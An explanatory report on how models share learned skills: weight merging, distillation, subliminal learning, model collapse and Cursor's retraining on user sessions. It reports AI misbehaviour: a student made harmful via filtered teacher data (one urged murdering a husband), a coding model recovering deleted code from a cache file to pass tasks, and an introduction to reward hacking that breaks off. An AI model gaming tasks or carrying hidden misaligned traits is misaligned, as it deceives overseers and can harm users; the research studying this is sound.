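Even so, merging very large numbers of copies looks difficult. Averaging 10,000 copies shrinks a change that only one copy made to 1/10,000 of its size, just as averaging gradients does. Adding the task vectors with a λ of 1 would keep each change at full size. But Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and the sum of 10,000 perpendicular vectors of equal length is 100 times as long as any one of them. Adding a vector that long would probably move the model far outside the region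 of low error.

Merging takes little computing time. Wang and colleagues merged nine specialists of 72 billion weights in 38 to 50 minutes on one graphics processor, so almost all of the lag comes from training the specialists and testing the result.

Developers can also keep the changes separate instead of blending them. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that store each specialist's low-rank adapter and send each input to the most suitable adapters. This protects a rare skill from dilution, but with thousands of adapters, the system would have to identify which one contains the discovery needed for a new task.

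## Distillation: training one model on another's outputs

In *distillation*, a developer runs one model, the *teacher*, and trains another, the *student*, to produce the same outputs. Unlike merging, this involves no arithmetic on the models' weights. Only outputs pass between the two networks, so they can differ in size and in the order of their units.

### Learning from small probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described the method for networks that sort images or sounds into classes. Such a network calculates a score z_i for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

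p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that a network looks at a photograph of a BMW and gives these scores:

| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 5 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Garbage truck | 3 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Carrot | −2 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

An ordinary label would teach the student only that the picture shows a BMW. The teacher's probabilities, or *soft targets*, also show that a BMW looks much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot. At temperature T = 1, the carrot's probability is so small that getting it wrong would hardly affect training, but at T = 4 it is large enough to matter.

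The student calculates its own probabilities q_i at the same temperature, and training lowers this loss:

L = −T² · Σ_i p_i · log q_i − c · log q_correct

The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second uses the true label and a temperature of 1, and Hinton and colleagues gave it a considerably lower weight, c. The first term is multiplied by T² because a higher temperature shrinks its gradients by a factor of about T². After training, the student runs at T = 1.

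In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained only on the labels, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The large network had trained on shifted copies of the pictures, which the smaller one never saw, so the smaller network evidently learned some tolerance for shifts from the probabilities.

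Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 3s in the test, mostly because its scores for that class were consistently too low. After they raised those scores by a constant chosen to give the best test result, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. A student can thus learn a skill from examples that never show it, and it can pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on in the same way.

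Distillation can also combine models. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition networks from different random starting weights. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. A single student trained on those averages reached 60.8%, keeping 86% of the improvement (a fidelity of 0.86). But the ten networks had all learned the same task from the same recordings, so the student became more reliable at that task without learning any new skills.

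### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a student is from its teacher is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i)

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under p and its probability under q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

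In a language model the outcomes are the possible next tokens, and the order of p and q makes a difference. *Forward* KL, D(teacher ‖ student), averages over what the teacher would write, so the student does badly if it rules out something the teacher might have chosen. *Reverse* KL, D(student ‖ teacher), averages over what the student would write, so the student does badly if it writes things that the teacher would not. Suppose that a proof can begin in two equally good ways. With logarithms to base 2, two students compare as follows:

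| | First opening | Second opening | Anything else | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.28 | 0.91 |
| Student B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 1.30 |

Forward KL is lower for B, which keeps both openings but often writes something useless, while reverse KL is lower for A, which has learned one opening well and nearly lost the other.

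### Text, probabilities and grades

The simplest way to distil a language model is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with R1, its reasoning model, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) recounts: small Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's worked solutions. According to Thinking Machines, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights reached 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, after training on R1's answers to 800,000 prompts. The method works between any two models, even from different companies, because the student needs nothing but the text. (Some developers forbid rivals to use their models' output this way.)

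Model-written text, or *synthetic data*, has become an ordinary part of training. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, says that 60% of the model's main training text of 10 trillion tokens was synthetic. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes fine-tuning on millions of examples whose answers came from the company's own specialised checkpoints. So a skill that one model learned through long reinforcement learning can be passed to later models as text.

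Synthetic data can also consist of tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the company's coding model on tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. A model can learn the wrong thing from flawed tasks. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

A developer who can run the teacher can instead train the student on the teacher's full probabilities at every token. The student then learns from the alternatives as well as the token the teacher picked. However, the two models must share a vocabulary, and the data are bulky. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so each position requires that many numbers. Upstage sends only the 4,096 numbers from which each teacher's last layer calculates the probabilities, and the student's machines do that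 calculation, which cuts the traffic 48-fold.

In both methods the student usually studies text that the teacher wrote. When it later works alone and makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation it has not trained on, and its errors can compound. *On-policy distillation* deals with this by having the student write the text. The teacher reads the result in a single pass and grades every token x:

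grade = log p_teacher(x) − log p_student(x)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the grade is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3 with natural logarithms, and training makes the token less likely in that context. Thinking Machines shows an example in which a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning got the lowest grades. The wrong final answer wasn't penalized, because it was predictable from what the student had already written.

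A grade for every token is much more informative than one reward for a whole attempt. For its Qwen3 models, Alibaba started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME'24. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (one graphics processor working for an hour). On-policy distillation of the same student raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines got a similar result with an 8-billion-weight model already trained on 400,000 model-written solutions, which improved from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates, by extending a trend line, that reaching 70% with more of the teacher's text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the text already existed.

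These savings don't account for the resources used to produce the teacher. Distillation can spread a strategy efficiently once a model has found it, but finding it still takes reinforcement learning or some other kind of search.

On-policy distillation also has trouble teaching knowledge that is new to the student. With reverse KL, the push on each token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it, so a name or fact the student would never write gets almost no push. Thinking Machines therefore trains on documents or on the teacher's text first. The student's flawed drafts may also be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's text is to the student. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, points out that the teacher's grades can then be unreliable, and that a low grade reduces one token's probability without indicating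 what should replace it.

### Pooling specialists

The teacher need not be larger than the student. Hugging Face observes that in most of the systems released in 2026, the teachers were copies of the student's own base model, each trained further in one domain. The procedure, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model to follow instructions, and copy it.
2. Train each copy in its own domain, usually with reinforcement learning, and freeze it.
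3. Let the student, normally another copy of the model from step 1, respond to prompts from all the domains.
4. Have the specialist for each prompt's domain grade the response, and adjust the student.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion weights, gives the objective as

L(θ) = Σ_i w_i · D(π_θ ‖ π_i)

where π_θ is the student, π_i is specialist i, and w_i is the importance that the developers assign to it. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists. Upstage used twelve for Solar Open 2, in fields ranging from mathematics and web search to safety and knowing when to decline to answer.

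Xiaomi compared MiMo-V2-Flash with its teachers test by test. The last column applies the fidelity formula to its figures:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 1.04 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 1.12 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 0.88 |
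| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 0.32 |

The student fully acquired the reasoning skills but missed most of the search specialist's advantage. Its creative writing score also fell, from 90.1 to 86.2. Values above 1 are possible partly because Xiaomi by default combines the teachers' grades with an outcome reward. Upstage left that reward out, accepting that the student could then at best match its specialists.

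Distillation doesn't dilute a rare skill as averaging does. If one copy in twelve has learned to search the web, it alone grades the responses to search prompts. Adding specialists doesn't increase the grading work either, since only one of them grades each response. The more likely limits are the student, whose single set of weights has to learn every skill, and the prompts, because someone has to find tasks that bring out each specialist's skill.

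Lessons from different domains can interfere with each other. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus-MOPD*, started from a model with 4 billion weights and trained five specialists, in mathematics, code, science, tool use and scientific safety. Students that each learned from one specialist recovered 92.9% of the specialists' gains, while a student that learned from all five recovered 78.5%. A single model trained on all five domains by reinforcement learning recovered 87.4%, so in this case training together worked better than training specialists separately and then combining them. Developers may still prefer separate specialists because they can improve one without retraining the others.

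### Distillation compared with merging

Specialists that share a base model can also be merged, which takes minutes. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, compared the two approaches on a model with 30 billion weights that handles both images and text. They had five specialists, in fields such as science problems, reading documents and operating computer screens, and averaged the scores on 19 tests:

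| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 |
| Base model after 200 steps of distillation | 67.7 |
| Equal-weight merge, no training | 67.6 |
| Equal-weight merge after 50 steps of distillation | 69.8 |
| Best specialist in each field | 70.9 |

Merging alone closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists, as much as 200 steps of distillation did. Using both closed 92%. The merge did well partly because two of the specialists already had broad training, and one of them scored 68.4 alone. But when the researchers used four narrow specialists instead, merging followed by distillation still beat distillation that started from the base model. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) alternates the two methods, merging again in any domain where the student lags. The extra merge can lower scores at first, but the student recovers more of the specialists' skill after another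 50 steps.

Developers differ in how much of the teacher's distribution they use. In *Motif 3* (2026), each of seven specialist teachers supplies only the probability of the token the student wrote. In *Micius-Flash* (2026), each of four specialist teachers supplies probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Chang and colleagues found that 50 training steps, starting from the merged model, added 0.5 points with the single probability and at least 1.7 points with 16 or more tokens.

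It is less clear that the student has to write its own training text. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, students that did so scored 1.2 points higher than students trained on fixed responses from the teachers. But Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that many such comparisons put fine-tuning on fixed text at an unfair disadvantage. They chose the best learning rate for each method separately and kept only the teachers' successful attempts. On a model with 8 billion weights and two sets of three specialists, fine-tuning on the teachers' text then recovered 98.2% and 99.0% of the specialists' gains. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text, recovered 97.9% and 99.3%, but took 15 and 23 times as many GPU hours, not counting the time spent once to generate the teachers' text. When Xie and colleagues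 repeated four published comparisons with these changes, the advantage of on-policy training shrank in all four, in one case from 34 points to 3.

Much of this improvement came from discarding the teachers' failed attempts, which raised the recovery from fine-tuning by 6.5 to 7 percentage points and the recovery from on-policy distillation by less than 2.

Merging matched both methods on the 8-billion-weight model, recovering 99.0% of the gains, but it recovered only 87.3% on a 1.7-billion-weight model. It also did worse when the specialists' skills overlapped, and unlike the other two methods, it cannot use teachers larger than the student. When 8-billion-weight teachers trained a 1.7-billion-weight student, fine-tuning on text recovered 99.3% of the gains on agent tasks, but scores in other fields fell by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation reduced that drop to 3.3 points but recovered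 only 73.3% of the gains on agent tasks.

Xie and colleagues recovered more than Yu, Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because they pooled three specialists at a time instead of five and tuned each method more carefully. None of these experiments pooled anywhere near thousands of copies.

As with merging, the final stage adds little to the lag. Chang and colleagues' 50 steps took under four hours on 24 graphics processors, and Xie and colleagues' longest run with an 8-billion-weight model took about two days on eight.

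### Turning a hint into weights

Deployed instances have no specialised training to pass on, but one may have a useful note in its context. Its outputs can then be used to train a copy of the same model that doesn't have the note.

Cursor used this method for Composer 2.5. During training, the model might make hundreds of tool calls in one task, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist. It gets an error message and carries on, and the mistake hardly changes the final reward. Cursor therefore goes back to the point just before the mistake and inserts a hint, which begins "Reminder: Available tools…" and lists them. With the hint in context, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Those probabilities become the targets for the model without the hint, for that turn only:

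teacher: π_θ(next token | context + hint)

student: π_θ(next token | context)

Training reduces the KL divergence between the two. Afterwards the model is more likely to choose a valid tool without a reminder. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that this avoids the expense of running a larger teacher. Cursor applied the method to several behaviours, including coding style and communication with users. It also used far more synthetic tasks than before, so we can't tell from Composer 2.5's better scores how much the hints contributed.

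The same method could carry the discovery about the failing test suite. A coding agent with a note in context that two tests may be writing to the same record would check for that early, while an agent without the note would probably start with the recently upgraded library. Training the model to act without the note as it does with it would give the habit to every instance that runs on the new weights, without any of them needing to find or load a note. Unlike averaging, this would not require many copies to have made the same discovery.

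A developer would still have to decide whether the lesson should be in every instance's weights, because the new habit wastes time in a project where the library really is at fault. Some hints also contain information that the student cannot work out. Zhang lists this among the ways that self-distillation can fail, since the student has to be able to reproduce the teacher's advantage without the extra context. A reminder to check for shared records meets this requirement because the evidence is in the project's files. If the hint named the faulty record in one company's database, the student could only memorise it, and would then be likely to blame that record in projects where it doesn't exist.

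## What distillation passes on unnoticed and what it loses

A language model can acquire traits that appear nowhere in its training text, including some the developer never meant to pass on, just as the student learned to recognise 3s without seeing one. A student can also miss much of what it was supposed to learn.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues call the unnoticed transfer *subliminal learning*. They published their experiments in *Nature* in April 2026, and Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises them. The main one went as follows:

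1. They instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to prefer a particular animal or tree, such as owls. This was the teacher.
2. The teacher produced sequences of numbers.
3. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal or tree.

A second student, used as a control, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference. The first student named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, and the control named the same one 12% of the time. Training on the first teacher's code had the same effect as training on its numbers.

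Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that gave harmful answers. They removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still became harmful. One student told a user who was fed up with their husband, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep," which Live Science used as the title of its article.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats. The student whose teacher preferred cats chose them in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for the control student. Fine-tuning on numbers therefore doesn't produce the preference by itself.

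Inspecting the number sequences would probably not reveal a teacher's bias. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's sequences from a neutral one's. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why the starting weights matter

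Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the argument compactly. Suppose that learning the trait changed the teacher's weights by Δ, and let the matrix J contain the rate at which each output changes with each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. One training step to reduce this difference changes the student's weights in proportion to

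δ = JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is Δ · δ = |JΔ|², which can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs that the student trains on. This holds even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

For example, imagine a model with two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is a, and its output on number tasks is a + 2b. A developer trains the teacher to like owls, which raises a, and therefore the number output, to 1. The student trains only to match that number. Gradient descent raises both weights, b twice as fast as a, and stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. The student has a fifth of the teacher's liking for owls.

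In a model that started from different weights, the number output might be 2b − a. Matching the same teacher would change a to −0.2, which means a slight dislike of owls. With billions of weights, such accidental effects would presumably mostly cancel out.

Li and colleagues tested how starting weights affect distillation, using a small network that reads handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained a teacher to read digits, then trained a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student classified 75% of real digits correctly if it started from the teacher's initial weights, but only 9.5%, about chance, if it didn't.

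The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a similar digit network through 100 full training runs. The direction that best matched the extra outputs was almost at right angles to the one that would improve digit reading, but leaned slightly towards it in 78% of steps. When they removed that lean from each update, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

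### Drift along a trait direction

In language models, the transferred trait seems to be a fairly simple change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal states in a roughly constant direction, called a *steering vector*. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar shift, and cancelling that shift removed more than half of the trait. A preference for giraffes did not transfer, and adding the giraffe vector directly to the model's internal states did not change its preferences either.

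Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how numbers could produce such a shift. For each response r to a prompt p, they calculate a *preference gap*:

G = log P(r | p, biased instruction) − average of log P(r | p, neutral instruction)

A single sequence may have a negative gap, but the average gap over everything the biased teacher writes is a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the teacher's output. Training on these sequences makes the student more likely to produce them, which tends to push it towards behaving as if it had the biased instruction.

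Each example has a tiny, unreliable effect on the student. Across single examples, the gap's correlation with movement along the trait direction was only 0.05 to 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted examples into groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

Penalising movement along the trait direction during training reduced a Qwen student's rate of harmful answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with no loss of accuracy on number sequences. However, the developer has to know in advance which trait to guard against.

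### Replications on open models

The effect varies greatly between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly. Some preferences shifted in the opposite direction. For example, Qwen became less likely to name elephants after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured them.

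Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is a quirk of low-rank adapters. In their experiments, it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction at the start of the context. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without one, close to the original model's 9%.

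*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a 2026 post by Lawrence Feng, disputes the claim about adapters. With a suitable learning rate and enough data, Qwen2.5-7B acquired the preference both with adapters of every size tested and when all the weights were trained. Training all the weights took far more data, up to a million examples, and repeating the same 10,000 examples was a poor substitute for new ones. The earlier failures therefore seem to have resulted from too little data, so they offer little reassurance about commercial distillation, which often uses far more than 10,000 examples.

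### Transfer between different models

Preferences usually transfer poorly between model families. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, students named owls in 7% to 29% of answers when the teacher that preferred owls was a copy of the same model, and in about 1% to 2% when it came from another family. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a misaligned Qwen teacher gave harmful answers 45% of the time, but students from other families did so less than 1% of the time.

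*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher to a random network, whose numbers encode the preference in a way that only a student with the same internal structure can recover. The paper uses this comparison to explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

That account doesn't fit every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's responses. Students from Pythia, a family of small open models, still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the original sequences gave them, while students from OLMo, another open family, acquired only 5% to 36%.

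Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually weak when students trained on numbers. Among Pythia students that exceeded every control, the preferred animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points with a teacher from the same model, and by less than 1 point when the two models differed in both starting weights and data order.

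In on-policy distillation, by contrast, when the teacher graded the student's own text with full probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and a shared base model gave no consistent advantage. This seems to happen because the teacher gives words such as "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions animals, and the student learns to match it. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer. Most of these experiments used models with only 160 million weights, but developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialists in much larger models.

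Animal preferences are harmless, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### How rare knowledge disappears

Knowledge can also vanish when each model trains on text written by the one before it. Suppose that one in 1,000 repair reports describes tests that fail because they share a database record. A model learns these frequencies exactly and writes 1,000 new reports, which are the only training data for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions shared records is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn the diagnosis from its predecessor. After ten such generations, the chance that the diagnosis has disappeared is about 84%.

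Researchers call this loss *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and errors then build up as each model learns from its predecessor's mistakes. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

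Developers can instead keep the first 1,000 reports and add each generation's output to them. The diagnosis can then become rarer in the training set, but it can't disappear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares the two approaches for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When data accumulated, generation i added at most 1/i² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays below 1.65 times the first generation's. Small language models trained on children's stories also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

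Flawed synthetic text can harm a model even when the original data is kept. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of such text can limit accuracy in a way that more data won't overcome. Still, models such as Solar Open 2 show that developers can use a great deal of synthetic text without collapse if they select it carefully and mix it with human writing.

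### Confident answers without the knowledge

A student model may copy its teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge that the imitation data didn't specifically cover, the students improved little or got worse. They had learned to write fluent, well-organised answers, which convinced raters who didn't check the facts.

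Training on such answers can even encourage the student to make up facts. If the teacher knows a date and the student doesn't, the student learns to state a date confidently in that kind of sentence. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) supports this. As a model learned facts that were new to it, it made more errors on facts it had known before.

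Later results limit how far this criticism applies. The small models trained on R1's worked solutions did well in competition mathematics, where a fluent wrong answer gets no credit. Worked solutions show the intermediate steps, and the students had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining. Distillation is less dependable for facts the student has never learned.

### Students too small for their teachers

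A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2019) trained small image networks with teachers of increasing size. The students improved at first and then got worse, even though the teachers kept getting better. Training a medium-sized network first and using it to teach the small one reduced the problem.

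This *capacity gap* may arise because a large teacher's probabilities reflect distinctions that a small student can't compute. Training the student to match them may use up capacity that would be more useful for learning simpler patterns. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) reports the same reversal in language models and attributes it to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on more than their size.

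Long chains of reasoning can be similarly hard for small models to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), Yuetai Li and colleagues found that models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short solutions, or from a smaller teacher, than from the long reasoning of a strong one. Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone.

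### Fidelity for each trait

Fidelity can therefore differ widely from one trait to another. In Li and colleagues' cat experiment, the teacher chose cats in about 90.1% of answers, so the student's fidelity was (91.1 − 3.1)/(90.1 − 3.1), or 1.01, for a trait that its training data never mentioned. By the same formula, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had a fidelity of only 0.32 for difficult web searches, a skill that its developers tried to transfer. A developer who tests only the intended skills would notice the poor search performance but not the preference for cats. Comparing the student with a control trained by a neutral teacher would help, but it requires another training run and reveals only the traits that someone tests for.

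## Retraining the shared model on deployment experience

Instances don't change their own weights as they work, but a developer can record their sessions and use the records to train the weights that every instance will run on next. Only a few products get new weights as often as every few hours. More often, users' sessions go into the training data of a model released months later, although people commonly believe, according to S&P Global (2026), that AI applications already learn on the job.

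### From a keypress to new weights

Tab, the Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit, is a simple example of the faster route. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or carries on typing. Training on such reactions takes six steps:

1. The editor logs what the model did and how the user reacted, if the developer may use that user's data.
2. The developer filters the logs. For its own edit-suggestion model, GitHub had language models grade the training samples and removed the ambiguous or uninformative ones.
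3. A rule converts each reaction into a reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights.
5. The developer tests the new checkpoint.
6. If it passes, it replaces the old one for all users, and the logging starts again.

The rule in step 3 can be simple. The open-source imitation of the Tab loop described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

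Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to choose the rewards. Suppose that Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion could then earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

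This is positive only when p is above 0.25, so a model trained to maximise reward will otherwise show nothing. (Cursor's actual rule also takes account of the size of the suggestion, among other things.) To raise the average reward, the training program moves the weights in the direction

average of R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, π(a | s) is the probability it gave to doing that, and R is the reward. The formula is exact only if the model being trained produced the actions. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new weights to users before it can collect data for the next one. In 2025 a round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

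The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a much larger model that works as a coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it.

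One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a task that starts with a short complaint that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The agent has to find the cause from the code and the server logs, which also contain unrelated warnings.

Delivering the new weights takes very little of the five hours. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies the infrastructure, explains that the full model is about a terabyte but that a training step leaves many weights unchanged. Sending only the changes can cut the transfer about twentyfold. The update usually reaches a cluster on the other side of the world in less than a minute, and the servers there pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load it.

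Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These are modest improvements, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many cycles they took. Part of the difficulty is that users' reactions are a noisy signal. In simulated training, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the program can reward the attempts that did better than the rest, but a real user's request gets only one attempt. If the user is happy, the model may have done well or the task may have been easy, and distinguishing the two requires a very large batch.

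A failed attempt also wastes a real person's time. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor can't build a model from scratch this way, because nobody would use a bad model long enough to improve it. Composer therefore learns to reason and use tools in simulation first.

The lag may grow as agents take on longer tasks. Users now typically respond within an hour of an edit. If an agent works alone for several hours, its user will respond less often, and Cassano expects the training cycle to get longer as a result. Jackson and colleagues expect those less frequent responses to be more informative, because they will be about finished work.

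### Why rewards teach habits better than facts

Suppose the agent in the failing test suite example was running on Composer, the programmer kept its repair, and the session earned a positive reward. The update then makes everything the agent wrote slightly more likely *in the context where it wrote it*. Since the agent named the shared database record only after reading the error logs and source files, training makes the model more likely to reach that sort of diagnosis from that sort of evidence. A new instance that hasn't seen the evidence still won't know that this company's tests share a record.

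The reward may also reinforce the forty minutes that the agent wasted on the software library. In Composer 2's simulated training, the final reward applies to every token the model produced, including the summaries it wrote to free up its context. Mistakes become less likely only if they are associated with worse results over many sessions. Cassano says it gets harder to work out which steps deserve credit as sessions get longer. One way to avoid this problem is Composer 2.5's training with hints, which corrects a single turn.

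Pooling sessions also dilutes each one, as averaging gradients across copies does. A session of 100,000 tokens is 1/50,000 of a cycle that collects 5 billion. The diagnosis from one company's test suite would almost certainly not get into the weights, but a fact that thousands of users run into, such as a renamed function in a popular library, still could, because agents that use the old name would keep producing errors.

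Dzhulgakov makes a similar distinction, saying that continued pretraining and fine-tuning on examples transfer new knowledge while reinforcement learning sharpens behaviour. But reinforcement learning may have done more than sharpen behaviour in Composer 2's simulated training. Some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. If so, the model's average score should rise while its best score over several attempts stays flat. Both rose for Composer 2, so it apparently became able to solve problems it couldn't solve before even with repeated tries.

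Some lessons from deployment reach the weights only because a person understood them first. Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent, heard from users that one of its models kept reporting bugs that weren't there. The model could have ruled them out by looking up the definition of a variable, but had no efficient tool for this. Rewarding the old model's behaviour could not have supplied the missing tools. Cognition built them, added them to both the product and the training setup, and retrained the model.

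### Broken tool calls and needless questions

A model may raise its reward without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's training on real users.

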